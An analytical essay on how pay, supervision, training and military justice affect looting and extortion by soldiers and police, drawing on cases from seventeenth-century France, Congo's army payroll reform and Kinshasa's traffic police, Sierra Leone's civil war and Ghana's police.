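Soldiers' pay improved in seventeenth-century France, so the effects of better pay can be studied there. John Lynn's *Giant of the Grand Siècle* (1997) describes how the French crown entered the Thirty Years' War in 1635 with armies it could not reliably pay or feed. Soldiers took food, money and lodging from villagers, many of them French subjects. Lynn calls this the "tax of violence" because it supported the army as a tax would have, but soldiers collected it by force and the treasury never saw the money.

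Some captains also committed fraud. They received money according to the number of men present at inspection, so they hired outsiders to stand in the ranks for the day. The French called these hired men *passe-volants*.

Conditions improved after a civil war ended in 1653 and France made peace with Spain in 1659. Michel Le Tellier and his son, the marquis de Louvois, ran the war ministry for most of the following three decades. They made pay more regular, stocked grain in magazines near the frontier, and had towns along the marching routes supply troops at the crown's expense. Civilian officials called intendants accompanied the armies and checked their accounts. Pillage of French subjects declined sharply, even though Lynn estimates that the army grew from about 125,000 men at its peak in the Thirty Years' War to about 340,000 in the 1690s.

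The army grew, so a fall in the number of soldiers can't explain the decline in looting. But regular pay came along with closer supervision, higher tax revenue and the end of civil war, and more of the fighting took place abroad. Lynn's account is persuasive that these changes together reduced looting, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from pay.

French armies also moved some of the burden to foreigners. In enemy territory they levied "contributions", fixed sums that a district paid to avoid having its villages burned. This extortion on the crown's behalf helped pay for the better discipline at home. Punctual pay does not prevent violence that a government orders. In 1689 the army burned towns across the Palatinate, in western Germany, on the orders of the king's government.

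### How a Congolese soldier's wage disappeared

The Congolese army has had the French captains' problem on a larger scale. Congo formed the army, known as the FARDC, in 2003 by merging several warring parties, each of which exaggerated its numbers (Wondo Omanyundu 2020, *Who's Stealing the FARDC's money?*). A South African assessment in 2004 estimated that 30 to 50% of the new army's soldiers were ghosts, meaning names on the payroll with no serving soldier behind them, whose wages someone else collected.

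Commanders could easily steal wages because the money passed down the chain of command in cash. A company commander who reported 150 men received 150 wages, the head of the European Union's military assistance mission told Bruxelles2 for *The reform of the army in the Congo*. If only 100 of the men existed, then at $92 a month, the lowest army wage in early 2020, the other 50 would bring him $4,600 a month. He could also keep part of what he owed the real men, who had no other way to get paid.

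Some commanders put ghost soldiers on the payroll because the army gave them too little money to run their units. They spent the extra wages on daily necessities.

The EU mission, EUSEC, began work on the problem in 2005. It supported a biometric census, which links each name to a physical feature such as a fingerprint, so an officer cannot easily invent a soldier or count him twice. It also helped separate payment from command, so the officer who reported the number of soldiers no longer handled their money.

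In 2012 the Congolese government started paying soldiers' wages into bank accounts. EUSEC had recommended moving one region a month, but the government found the money to move ten at once. According to Bruxelles2, 70,000 of 130,000 soldiers were soon paid this way. Bank payment also helped the army find ghost soldiers, because a wage that nobody withdrew within three months was probably assigned to someone who did not exist.

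According to Wondo Omanyundu, paying soldiers through banks prevented some embezzlement and made wages more punctual. The census by itself had done less. When the army reorganised its units in South Kivu in 2011, six years after the reform began, its official strength there fell from 35,000 to under 16,000. The numbers had become inflated again partly because the government kept absorbing rebel groups, sometimes in haste.

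### Where the money still leaked

Regiments far from any bank, and some new ones, could still take their pay in cash. Commanders whose men were paid through banks could hide deaths and desertions, then forge a power of attorney to withdraw the money. A former bank employee told Wondo Omanyundu that widows regularly complained of someone emptying their dead husbands' accounts.

The reform's largest gap was that only basic wages went through the banks. Bonuses for operations, food, health care, funerals and command duties still came in cash. The researcher Judith Verweijen listed seven kinds of bonus, which together were worth more than the wages, so the reform protected less than half of the money meant for the troops.

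Bank pay also had drawbacks that were hard to avoid. Commanders who had used ghost wages to cover running costs lost that income and did not necessarily get a proper budget to replace it. Once soldiers' pay no longer depended on their commander, they felt less obliged to turn up, and he lost some authority over them. Units moved between registration and the first payment, which left their records out of date. Bankers disliked having soldiers with Kalashnikovs queue in the branch, but this was easier to fix, by spreading out the payments.

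The officers who lost money also had the power to obstruct the change. *The EU's Support to Security System Reform* (More and Price, 2011) draws on interviews held in spring 2010 with people involved in the European effort. Many of them thought the missions' job was technical. More and Price object that a technical reform still takes power away from somebody, and that donors often described the resulting resistance as a lack of political will.

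The reform partly lasted. In *Mission de Capitalisation du Programme Progress*, Bourges and Guicherd (2021) reviewed the EU programme that followed EUSEC and found that the army still based its personnel management on EUSEC's database. They judged the gains real but fragile.

The police had similar trouble five years later. An audit of 158,000 police files found nearly 40% of them suspect, according to allAfrica's *Un audit signale près de 40% d'agents fictifs ou inactifs* (2026). These files may cost more than $230 million a year, or about $300 a month each. The government had doubled police pay the year before, which probably also doubled the money people could collect on a ghost officer's wage.

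### Whether punctual pay reduced abuse

There is little evidence that the Congolese reform made soldiers treat civilians better. Nobody appears to have compared looting by regiments paid through banks with looting by those paid in cash. Soldiers looted Minova in November 2012, only weeks after the first bank payments, so we can infer little from it about the new system's effect.

On 20 February 2020, attackers ambushed a jeep north of Goma, killed the seven soldiers in it and took over $100,000 in cash. The money was the wages of the 3416th regiment, one of the regiments still not paid through banks. Over the next few days soldiers killed four civilians, all of them Hutu. Wondo Omanyundu, using data from a project that records violence in the region, connects the killings to the soldiers' anger at losing their pay. The army said that the four died in crossfire.

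If the soldiers killed in revenge, it may have been for the seven comrades they had just lost as well as for the missing wages, and their choice of Hutu victims suggests that they blamed a particular community. Paying them through a bank would have kept the cash off the road and perhaps prevented the ambush. It is much less clear that missing wages alone would have led them to kill.

Three weeks earlier, soldiers from another regiment in the same territory had accused their commander of taking some of their food. They fired into the air and refused to intervene in a kidnapping, and a mob then lynched four suspected kidnappers. The army's spokesman said that the commander had only sold some frozen fish, before it rotted, to buy meat, and that one soldier had complained. Civilians suffered because soldiers stopped protecting them, a harm that a count of looting incidents would miss.

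Bourges and Guicherd argue that discipline cannot improve without better living conditions for serving soldiers. Verweijen doubts that higher wages alone would stop embezzlement, because commanders earn considerably more from roadblocks, mines and smuggling than from stolen wages, and pass some of that income up to the officers who appointed them. Both views can be right, since a private paid on time may still have to collect money for his commander.

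### Double pay behind closed banks

In March 2025, with the M23 rebels holding eastern Congo's two largest cities, the government doubled the salaries of soldiers and police. Official monthly pay had averaged between $100 and $200 since 2022. An officer in North Kivu told Reuters that his troops had not received the increase, or even their basic salaries for two months, because the banks had shut when Goma fell (Corey-Boulet 2025, *Congo doubles salaries for beleaguered army amid rebel advance*).

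In the formula's terms, the government had doubled $w$ for men whose $r$ was zero. Paying soldiers through banks had removed the commander from the payment chain, but it made their pay depend on a branch in a city that the enemy could capture. The soldiers retreating from the fallen city, who needed their wages most, lost them.

Bonuses, which the reform had left in cash, caused trouble the following year. At the end of April 2026 a military court in Kisangani began trying 84 soldiers for revolt, refusing to fight and wasting ammunition. According to allAfrica's *Procès à Kisangani de 84 soldats des FARDC*, prosecutors said that in February the men had refused to fight at Pinga, in North Kivu, citing unpaid bonuses, and that gunfire in the town followed. The shooting panicked residents, according to allAfrica's *Plus de 80 militaires des FARDC poursuivis pour révolte*. In an account allAfrica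 also carried, the army said the men withdrew from the front line near Rutoboko and fired into the air against their commander's orders.

The regional commander wanted the trial to teach the troops a lesson. An army spokesman said no claim could justify breaking orders at the front. A defence lawyer said there was no evidence and that the trial would destabilise the army. On 15 May the court sentenced 58 of the men to three years in prison and acquitted 16. It declined to rule on the other ten because the fast-track procedure did not apply to them, according to allAfrica's *Plus de 50 militaires condamnés à 3 ans de servitude pénale*. allAfrica's *Tribunal militaire de garnison de Goma* reports that in another case a court sentenced 66 soldiers of the same regiment to death.

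None of the 84 soldiers was charged with looting, so the case links late bonuses only to indiscipline, and the only evidence for that link is the soldiers' own explanation. Men who had fled the enemy would have had an obvious reason to talk about bonuses instead. But several reports describe the bonuses as late, and the army responded that the men had no right to raise the issue. The army bans collective complaints, so soldiers have few legal ways to press for their money.

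The bonuses of the reserve force, which fights alongside the army, were in dispute by October 2026. The defence minister contested the list of recipients and so had asked for a freeze on the bank accounts used to pay them, according to Africa Intelligence's *Questions raised over possible embezzlement of army reservists' bonuses* (2026). If the list contains ghost reservists, a freeze would stop the theft, but it would also delay the bonuses of every real reservist paid from those accounts.

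### Nigeria's disputed pay law

*Military Veterans Demand N250,000 Minimum Wage for Soldiers* (Dada, 2026) reports that more than 70 retired Nigerian officers met senior commanders in Abuja in July 2026 to demand at least 250,000 naira a month for the lowest-paid soldier. They said that parliament had approved this in October 2025, that the Senate had put the money into the 2026 budget, and that President Bola Tinubu had signed the law in November with three months of back pay. One of the organisers accused the defence establishment of a U-turn because it had begun asking the veterans for documents to prove that the increase existed.

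The defence minister credited his own efforts for an earlier rise from 49,000 to 100,000 naira. The veterans replied that the rise came from an increase in the national minimum wage unrelated to the new law.

In August Tinubu announced pay rises of 30% for generals, 50% for ranks from warrant officer to colonel and 80% for the ranks below, starting on 1 September. The lowest-paid private would get about 187,000 naira, according to allAfrica's *Military Minimum Wage Hits N187,000 As Tinubu Approves 30-80% Pay Rise* (2026). That is a quarter less than the veterans say the law guarantees.

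The announced figures are also inconsistent. *Tinubu Approves Up to 80% Pay Rise for 250,000 Armed Forces Personnel* (Elumoye and Aborisade, 2026) reports that the yearly salary bill will rise from 660 to 924 billion naira, or 40%. Everyone below the generals gets a raise of at least 50%, so the total could rise by as little as 40% only if generals drew half or more of the army's wages. Perhaps the percentages apply to only part of a soldier's pay, or one of the figures is wrong.

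Soldiers celebrated in barracks and at the front on 30 September, when their September salaries arrived with the increase (Omonobi, 2026, *Military personnel receive new salary increases*). Defence Headquarters confirmed the payments (Aleke, 2026, *DHQ Confirms Implementation of Salary Increase for Military Personnel*). A week later it was still too early to know whether the raise would change how soldiers behave. A private who believes the veterans has received a large raise but has also learned that the government may pay less than the law says.

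### Why soldiers discount a promise

Back pay could deter a soldier from stealing if he were sure of collecting it, because he would lose it if he were dismissed. If he could steal $50 a month with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, $450 in back pay would deter him even if his wage were no higher than he could earn elsewhere. A ruler could then hold back a few months' pay from each recruit instead of paying a wage premium.

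Few soldiers can be that sure of collecting their pay. A soldier has to survive, his unit has to stay on the payroll, his officers have to pass on the money, and the treasury has to have it. According to PressAfrik's *après une alerte du FMI, Félix Tshisekedi lance un audit*, Congo's president ordered an audit of the state payroll in February 2026 after the International Monetary Fund called for rapid reforms. The cabinet minutes it cites include a warning that payroll imbalances could lead to late wages.

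The ruler also has less reason to pay once he no longer needs the soldier. He needs men to fight this month, and a promise of money next year costs him nothing today. A supplier who doubts such a promise can refuse to deliver or go to court, but a soldier who refuses to serve is committing a crime. The mutineers of 1600 forced the crown to pay them by holding a town, while the men from Pinga went to prison.

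A soldier who doubts he will be paid will therefore tend to prefer something he can carry off now. If defeats also cut the service he expects from ten months to two, the wage needed to keep him honest rises from $145 to $325 even if he is sure of being paid in full, and to $650 if he expects to receive only half of it.

For a ruler short of money, paying a modest wage every month probably deters more theft than promising a large one and paying only part of it. Suppose he promises $250 a month but pays only half of it, as soldiers expect. That $125 is too little to deter the soldier in the ten-month example. A wage of $150 that always arrives would deter him and cost the treasury only $25 more per soldier each month.

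## Supervision, training and commanders who take a share

A regular monthly wage, even a modest one, deters theft only if the enforcer thinks he might get caught. Supervision raises the chance of getting caught because someone besides the thief and his victim can see the theft. The supervisor may be a sergeant on patrol, an inspector who visits a checkpoint without warning, or an official who reviews camera footage.

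Seeing an abuse is not enough, because the supervisor also has to do something about it. If he learns of an abuse with probability $s$, and acts on what he learns with probability $a$, the detection probability is

$$p = s \times a$$

The police officer in the earlier example can extort $50 a month. If his inspector learns of half of all abuses and acts on every one he learns of, a wage of $150 keeps the officer honest. If the inspector still learns of half but acts on only one in ten of those, the necessary wage is $1,050. More patrols and reports raise $s$, the share of abuses the inspector learns of, but not $a$, the share of those he acts on.

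Inspection by outsiders can reduce theft by officials. The economist Benjamin Olken tested this in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In some of them he raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%, and the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points. Officials there also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which the auditors were less likely to treat as theft.

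### When the supervisor profits

A supervisor who takes a share of the proceeds loses income each time he reports a theft. If a commander has ten officers who each extort $50 a month and hand him $15 of it, he gains $150 a month. If the ruler catches crooked commanders one time in ten, it takes a wage premium of $1,350 to keep him honest.

That could still be worth the money. If an honest commander raised the probability of catching his officers from 0.1 to 0.5, the ruler could pay each of the ten $400 a month less. But this calculation assumes that someone who isn't taking a share would catch a corrupt commander one time in ten.

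Victims could in principle report abuses over the commander's head. Harris, Borcan and colleagues (2025) note in *Proud to Belong*, a study of Ghana's police, that complaint systems tend to fail because officers can jail or injure the people who complain.

### The quota at Kinshasa's police stations

In *The Real State*, Sanchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues (2022) studied how one of the two traffic police battalions in Kinshasa, Congo's capital, made its money in June and July 2015. They spent three years getting to know people in and around the battalion, then covered about half of it in the study.

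Officially, an officer who sees an offence takes the driver to the police station. There a judicial police officer, who can bring charges, sends the case to a separate fine collection agency, and the driver pays at a bank. Street officers earned $69 a month and station commanders $103.

The station commander phoned each team of four officers every morning and told them how many drivers to bring in, 6.5 on average. At the station, judicial officers threatened the driver with a charge, then bargained over a bribe for dropping it. The judicial officers and the commander shared the money. Street officers kept what they collected at the crossing, mostly a 50-cent toll that drivers call the "salute of the cola nut".

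An average station's monthly income looked like this:

| Source | Dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Fines | 2,995 |
| Bribes paid to officers in the street | 4,451 |
| Bribes paid at the station | 7,667 |

Sánchez de la Sierra and colleagues put fines at 22% of the revenue and bribes at 78%. Station bribes, which come through the quota, made up 63% of all bribes. *The Real State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues, 2024), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, puts total revenue at five times the income from fines, as the dollar figures above also imply. Four of the researchers later summarised the published results in allAfrica's *Kinshasa's Traffic Cops Run an Extortion Scheme* and put the station bribes' share at 68%.

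Officers take drivers to the station instead of taking bribes on the spot because many private drivers carry little cash, and most taxi and minibus drivers do not own their vehicles and cannot prove to the owner that they paid a bribe. At the station the police can summon the owner and bargain with him directly. Bribes there averaged $20, against $46 for a fine, so a driver saved money by paying the bribe. The police gained nothing from a fine, which went through a bank to the treasury.

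About 23% of the drivers brought in phoned a "protector", usually a senior police or army officer. Of the drivers with a protector, 58% paid a bribe, averaging $15, compared with 71% and $24 for those without one. Taxi drivers were the least likely to have a protector.

The commander and his two judicial officers each made about $2,570 a month on average from the scheme, roughly 25 times the commander's official wage. About three-quarters of commanders paid a senior official to keep their posts, at an average of $124 a month. One explained that he needed an "umbrella", a superior who would protect him if anyone accused him. The senior officials best placed to supervise the commanders were therefore also profiting from the scheme.

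Street officers in Kinshasa were under fairly close and effective supervision, but their commander used it to make them extort. He set a target every morning and could count the cars in his yard by evening. Only a general, together with the interior ministry, could dismiss an officer, but the commander could confiscate an officer's police vest for a few hours or post him to a "sterile" intersection that few cars passed. One officer lost several hours' work this way because he had not brought in enough vehicles.

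### What it took to see the scheme

To measure the bribes, the researchers, like a ruler, needed honest reports about dishonest men. They paid the judicial officers to record each case. Staff of the fine collection agency, who worked in the same stations, kept separate records on blank paper to avoid notice. Neither group knew that the other was reporting. Each evening, the judicial officers' supervisors also checked the forms against the station's private register of bribes, which the police kept to divide the money correctly.

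At the crossings, 30 observers from the city's transport department each watched one officer a day from a street corner. The observers knew that hidden supervisors were checking their work. The researchers flew in a coordinator and an auditor from other parts of the country, because people without local friends were less likely to collude.

The operation needed 160 people for a month to cover about half of one battalion. A government might do it more cheaply, since it could order its staff to cooperate, but officers who expected punishment would probably hide the register. The researchers avoided this problem because they had spent years building trust with people in the agency and were not there to punish anyone.

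### Halving the quota

The researchers then tested how the commanders' demands affected traffic. Between 20 June and 20 July 2015, they picked days at random for each of 18 teams. Early each chosen morning, before the commander made his usual call, they asked him to set that team's quota at no more than half its normal level. They paid him for the bribes he would lose, based on estimates made before he knew about the experiment, and warned him that they would not work with him again if he cheated.

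On average, the commanders made about two-thirds of the reduction they had agreed to. The comparison below covers 337 team-days and counts every chosen day, whether or not the commander complied.

| Average per day at each crossing | Normal days | Days chosen for a lower quota |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with an accident | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Hours with a traffic jam | 1.47 | 1.12 |
| Attempts to take a driver to the station | 11.2 | 8.7 |
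| Minutes each officer spent away with drivers | 49 | 36 |
| Taxi drivers taken in | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The fall in accidents is large and statistically strong. The fall in traffic jams is less certain, because another table in the same 2022 paper shows the average dropping only from 1.46 hours to 1.37.

Sanchez de la Sierra and colleagues also estimated that the quota caused nearly all the accidents at these crossings and 65% of the traffic jams. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the range they tested. They found that each extra driver in the quota added 0.225 hours with an accident, so a quota of 6.5 would account for about 1.5 hours a day. The actual total was only 0.84 hours, so the effect cannot be linear all the way down to a quota of zero. In the later summary, the researchers put the share of jams at 40% and called it "suggestive rather than conclusive".

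The quota also seems to have produced false accusations. More than half of the accusations against drivers were for offences that no third party could check, such as a dangerous manoeuvre. The share was about three-quarters among the extra accusations that came with a higher quota. Observers at the crossings noted about a third as many plainly false accusations on days with a lower quota, though these were rare and the result is only weakly significant. Drivers have less reason to obey the rules if they can be brought in whether or not they break them.

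Each driver added to the quota brought the station another $8.31 in bribes but did not detectably increase fines. Street officers did not take more bribes for themselves when the quota fell, so the commander's restraint reduced total bribes.

The experiment shows what happens when a commander demands less, but not whether inspections or threats would make him do so, because the researchers paid him to. It lasted a month and covered unarmed police in stations where the researchers already had friends. Soldiers in a war zone might find it easier to replace the lost income.

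### Why higher pay for street officers would miss the cause

Doubling a street officer's wage from $69 to $138 would not have changed the morning phone call. He would still have had to fill the quota to keep his place at the crossing, and his commander could have raised the quota or taken part of the wage increase. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave street officers a one-off cash payment, and their commanders took 30% of it, almost entirely in cases where some teams had received money and others had not. This suggests that commanders kept the power to redistribute what their men received, but did not seize all of it.

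A wage premium may even help a corrupt commander. If he can dismiss his officers, the premium gives them more to lose, so they will work harder to please him. The limit on dismissals in Kinshasa would have weakened this effect, but many commanders of soldiers and guards can dismiss subordinates more easily.

Paying the commander instead would address the cause, but it could be expensive. By the same formula, a commander who can make $2,570 a month from bribes, could earn $100 elsewhere and expects to keep his post for ten months needs a wage of about $2,400 if he has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. If the chance is one in two, he needs about $360. Paying commanders to stop extorting also gives other commanders a reason to start. Sanchez de la Sierra and colleagues suggest paying commanders off, or letting them collect some payments legally, but they warn that the commanders' expectations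 might rise with their income, as may have happened with Ghana's police.

The researchers' other proposals would make extortion harder rather than less tempting. The government could stop police from bringing charges on an officer's word alone, or put up traffic lights so that a missing officer did less harm. It could also let stations keep part of the fines for real offences, which would reward police for stopping drivers who broke the law. But officers would still have a reason to leave the crossing, and allAfrica reports that the researchers worry congestion could get worse.

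### Discipline inside Sierra Leone's armed factions

The Kinshasa police took money without much bloodshed. In Sierra Leone's civil war, which ended in 2002, fighters looted, raped, killed and cut off people's hands, and some units were far worse than others. Humphreys and Weinstein (2006) tried to explain the difference in *Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War* by surveying former fighters from the war's five factions and comparing how abusively their units had behaved.

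One theory is that a fighting group that takes food, money and labour from civilians has reasons to hold back. If its fighters take so much that people starve or flee, there will be nothing to take next time, so a group that plans to stay should leave people enough to live on.

Three things might prevent this. Farmers might be too poor to have much surplus to come back for. Rival groups might take whatever the first group leaves. The group's own members might also grab what they can, because each looter keeps his loot while the whole group bears the loss of civilian support. Rulers face this last problem on a larger scale with predatory soldiers.

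Humphreys and Weinstein defined abuse to include theft, maiming, sexual assault and anything else that stops people from producing or drives them away. They examined whether a unit's abusiveness was correlated with where it fought or with how it was organised.

A unit's organisation mattered most to how abusive it was. Units were more abusive if they had recruited people with material rewards, lacked ways to punish indiscipline, or had members from a mixture of ethnic groups. These patterns held even when Humphreys and Weinstein accounted for each unit's faction. Competition between groups for territory made little difference once they allowed for the units' own characteristics. Whether fighters were operating in their home communities also made little difference.

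The finding on punishment is useful to a ruler because he can change how a unit disciplines its members more easily than he can change the terrain or the war. But the evidence has two weaknesses. Former fighters were describing abuses that they or their comrades had committed, and had reason to play them down. The units being compared also differed in other ways. A commander who cared about civilians would probably have both punished looters and recruited more carefully, so copying his rules under a different commander might achieve less.

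If people who join for money are more abusive, a high wage might attract the wrong men. The Sierra Leone evidence is therefore a reason to be careful about whom higher pay attracts, but it does not show that higher pay makes soldiers loot. A soldier rewarded for joining already has the money or expects to take it from civilians, whereas one who loses his wage if he loots has a reason not to.

Ethnic mixture is even harder to act on. Humphreys and Weinstein suggest that people with shared ties know one another's reputations and find it easier to punish misconduct. A ruler who recruited each unit from a single ethnic group might get better discipline within units, but the soldiers might also be more loyal to one another than to the ruler.

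### The commander's dilemma

Most recruits are reluctant to kill, so armies train them to overcome that reluctance. The same training makes it harder for commanders to keep soldiers' violence within the limits they want, because some soldiers who are used to hurting people will do it for their own reasons. Police chiefs mostly do not face this problem, which the political scientist Amelia Hoover Green calls the commander's dilemma in a 2018 book of that name.

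Hoover Green argues that punishment alone is a poor solution because officers see so little of what soldiers do. She puts more weight on political education, which regularly teaches soldiers why the group is fighting, whom it may harm and why it should spare everyone else. A soldier who believes this may refrain from abuse even when no officer is present. In Becker-Stigler terms, the teaching reduces what he gains from abuse, so the ruler can deter him with a lower probability of detection.

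Her main case is El Salvador's civil war of 1980 to 1992, in which the left-wing rebels spent much more time on political education than the army did. Of the abuses reported to it, the UN-sponsored truth commission attributed about 85% to state forces and their allies and about 5% to the rebels. The contrast fits her argument, but the state's leaders and officers ordered or approved much of the killing, and better-educated soldiers might have carried out those orders more reliably. Comparing units on the same side is therefore more useful for judging predation than comparing the army with the rebels.

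### Training Ghana's police to be honest

Few governments have tested whether training can make enforcers more honest. Harris and colleagues ran one of the best available trials with Ghana's police in greater Accra, and described it in a June 2025 draft. Traffic police there had a reputation for taking bribes even after their pay doubled in 2010.

The researchers randomly chose 21 of 32 police districts for the training, and about half of the traffic officers in those districts took part. Police duty rosters largely determined which officers attended. The training took place on two days, a week apart, in April and May 2019. A former Brazilian police inspector asked officers why they had joined, had them describe an ideal officer and act out encounters with drivers, and encouraged them to see themselves as "Agents of Change". Officers then received monthly messages in WhatsApp groups, and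 in December the police held a ceremony and gave out lapel pins.

Twenty months after the course, the researchers interviewed 412 officers by phone and asked each to toss a coin four times in private. An officer earned 10 cedis, a little less than an hour's pay, for every tail he reported. Nobody could check any one answer, but honest officers would report three or four tails about 31% of the time. Officers in untrained districts reported three or four tails nearly twice as often, and trained officers were about 17 percentage points less likely than they were to do so.

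Trained officers also scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on questions about their professional values and their attitudes to citizens. This gain is modest, and it is less certain after correcting for having tested several outcomes. The training may have made individual officers more honest, but it had no reliable effect on whether they reported their colleagues' misconduct or whether senior officers monitored their juniors.

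Officers' behaviour on the road improved only temporarily after the training. Before it, officers in the comparison districts each filed about one case every five months. In the three months afterwards, officers in the trained districts each filed an extra 0.26 cases a month, more than doubling the rate, and convictions and fines rose too. The difference then faded. A second, smaller rise followed the award ceremony, which suggests that the course needed repeating.

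These records cover only 17 districts and do not measure bribes. The researchers had planned to follow minibus drivers and count the payments they made, but the pandemic prevented it. Officers who file more cases may be taking fewer bribes or simply working harder, although a case that ends in a conviction is one the officer did not drop in exchange for a bribe.

Harris and colleagues also found that junior officers in the trained districts were about 12 percentage points less likely to be promoted over the next two years than junior officers elsewhere, all of whom were promoted. They had not planned this comparison, and it involves a small group. One explanation is that superiors held back juniors who had become less willing to go along with bribery. If so, a ruler who trains the lower ranks but leaves their commanders alone harms the careers of honest officers.

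### Cameras, trackers and the people who watch the recordings

Body cameras let supervisors see encounters they would otherwise never see, but studies of cameras have had mixed results. Harris and colleagues cite a study in Brazil in which body cameras reduced excessive force, and one in India in which traffic cameras led officers to write more tickets. But a randomised trial of more than 2,000 officers in Washington, DC, found no detectable effect of body cameras on the use of force or on complaints.

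Cameras probably make less difference where officers already expect scrutiny, which may be why Washington's results differ from Brazil's. Rules about when officers must record, and whether anyone reviews the footage, could matter just as much. None of the three studies measured extortion directly, and city police work in very different conditions from soldiers retreating through a town at night. An enforcer planning a robbery can also switch off his camera, so unless gaps in the recording count against him, cameras will catch only careless offenders.

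Most footage goes unwatched because there is so much of it. If 1,000 officers each record four hours a day, watching it all would take 500 people working eight hours a day. Five people could check a random 1% instead. If an officer extorts money once per shift, the reviewers would have a 1% chance of seeing it on a given day and a 22% chance of seeing at least one instance over 25 shifts. Random checks therefore work reasonably well against habitual offenders but poorly against someone who loots once.

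Software can search the rest of the footage. Suppose it examines 10,000 encounters a day, of which 50 are abusive, and it flags 90% of the abusive ones and 2% of the others. It will flag 45 abusive encounters and 199 others. Reviewers then have 244 clips to watch instead of 10,000, but more than four in five show an officer who did nothing wrong. A force that punished officers based on the flags alone would punish mostly innocent ones, and officers who expect punishment whether or not they steal have little reason to stay honest.

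Location trackers could show where each soldier was. At Minova, where investigators had to rely on roll-call lists, trackers would have reduced the number of suspects, though they could not have shown what the soldiers did there. Soldiers can throw trackers away, and an enemy may be able to detect the signal, so an army has good reasons not to use them near the front.

All this equipment raises $s$, the chance that someone learns of an abuse. Whether it raises the detection probability depends on who gets the recordings. If they go to a station commander like those in Kinshasa, the equipment would make his quota easier to enforce, because he can check how many drivers each officer stopped and whether anyone kept back a bribe, and he could use a tracker to see which of his men had left a profitable crossing.

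Sending the recordings to a separate agency avoids this, but the agency also needs the power to act on them. In Kinshasa, fine collection staff from a separate agency sat in police stations so small that they could hear every bargain, and for a month they wrote down what drivers paid. They could not stop the bargaining because the judicial officers had much more powerful friends in the justice ministry. The staff's own superiors had settled for an arrangement in which the police sent them a certain number of drivers to fine.

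## Courts-martial and summary punishment

Unlike the fine collectors in Kinshasa, an army's officers, military police and courts can act on what they learn by jailing a soldier, dismissing him or, in some countries, executing him. Whether this deters predation depends on which offences they pursue and how often they punish the right man.

### From arrest to sentence

A court-martial is a military court that tries members of the armed forces. A case usually starts when someone reports an offence and the military police or the soldier's own officers detain him. An investigator then questions witnesses. In the British and American tradition, the commanding officer has had much of the say over whether to drop the matter, punish the soldier himself or send the case towards a court-martial. In Congo, whose system descends from Belgian law, a military prosecutor outside the soldier's unit brings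 the charge.

A court-martial panel, mostly of officers, hears the prosecution and the defence and decides whether the accused is guilty. A higher court or a senior commander may then confirm, reduce or cancel the sentence. Congo's garrison tribunals try soldiers below the rank of major, and higher military courts try senior officers and hear appeals.

A looter goes free if any of these steps fails. If there are four steps and each works 70% of the time, he is punished only about 24% of the time.

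In summary punishment, a commander punishes a soldier himself, without a panel or prosecutor. Modern armies limit him to minor penalties. An American commander can take half of a soldier's pay for two months and give him 45 days of extra duty, but the soldier can usually demand a court-martial instead. In older armies a provost, the officer in charge of military police, could flog or hang a man on the spot.

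A provost who catches a soldier leaving a house with stolen goods serves as the witness, so the victim does not have to testify and the soldier's comrades see the punishment within the hour. But the soldier has no defence lawyer or appeal, and a wrongful hanging cannot be reversed.

### What mistakes cost

Courts that punish innocent soldiers weaken the deterrent for everyone. Let $e$ be the chance that the army punishes a soldier who did nothing wrong. An honest soldier now keeps his wage only with probability $1-e$, and the one-month wage that keeps him honest becomes

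$$w \ge v + b\,\frac{1-p}{p-e}$$

If a soldier can earn $100 elsewhere or take $50 by looting, and the probability of detection is 0.5, the wage needed to deter looting is $150 when the army never punishes the innocent. It rises to $200 if an innocent soldier has a one-in-four chance of punishment, and to $350 if his chance is 0.4. If he is as likely to be punished as a looter, no wage deters looting.

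The Minova trial, with its roll-call lists, came close to that. In May 2014 the court convicted only two of the 39 defendants of rape, and the defendants had no right of appeal.

### Offences against the ruler and offences against civilians

Military law usually forbids looting, rape and extortion as well as desertion, mutiny, cowardice and disobedience. But an army has stronger reasons to pursue offences that deprive the ruler of the use of his soldiers than offences that harm civilians. A sergeant notices a missing man at the next roll call, and officers can testify to his absence. A robbed farmer has to complain to the robber's own side, and a commander who takes up the complaint admits that he failed to control his men and may lose his share of the takings.

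When soldiers run from the front and rob people along the way, the army can try them for desertion, which is much easier to prove than individual thefts. Some looters will go to prison as a result. But the army can't use this charge against a soldier who stays at his post and charges drivers to pass it, because he hasn't deserted.

### Three Congolese trials

In March 2024 Congo lifted a moratorium on executions that had lasted about 20 years, citing treachery and espionage in its armed conflicts. Radio France Internationale, the French public broadcaster, counted at least 507 soldiers convicted between the start of 2025 and early November 2026, 381 of whom were sentenced to death, according to PressAfrik's *Plus de 500 militaires condamnés depuis 2025* (2026). Three trials from this period show how much the courts' treatment varies with the offence.

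| | Walikale, 2026 | Musienene, 2025 | Lubero, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences | Revolt, disobedience, cowardice, wasting munitions | Fleeing the enemy, looting | Rape and murder of civilians |
| Speed | Verdict 17 days after arrest | Hearings from Monday to Friday | 12 days of hearings, for crimes dating from 2021 to 2024 |
| Death sentences | 66 | 55 | 2 |
| Prison terms | 1 | 4 | 23 |

The Walikale case began on 20 October 2026, when military police set up a roadblock at Ntoto to stop soldiers returning from the front. The two sides exchanged fire, and a soldier and a civilian died. allAfrica's *66 militaires condamnés à mort* lists the charges as revolt, refusal to obey, cowardice and wasting munitions. Some local reports also mention murder, which prosecutors charged earlier in the case, according to The Rio Times' *Congo Court Sentences 66 Soldiers to Death* (2026). No report mentions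 a conviction for killing the civilian.

At Musienene the army had arrested 66 soldiers for pillaging along a main road after they retreated from the M23, so civilians were among the victims. The presiding magistrate nevertheless explained the sentences in military terms. According to The Independent (Uganda), he promised to track down "those who leave the front without orders", those who flee and those who break military regulations. Because the court tried flight and looting together, the verdict does not show whether looting alone would have led to death sentences.

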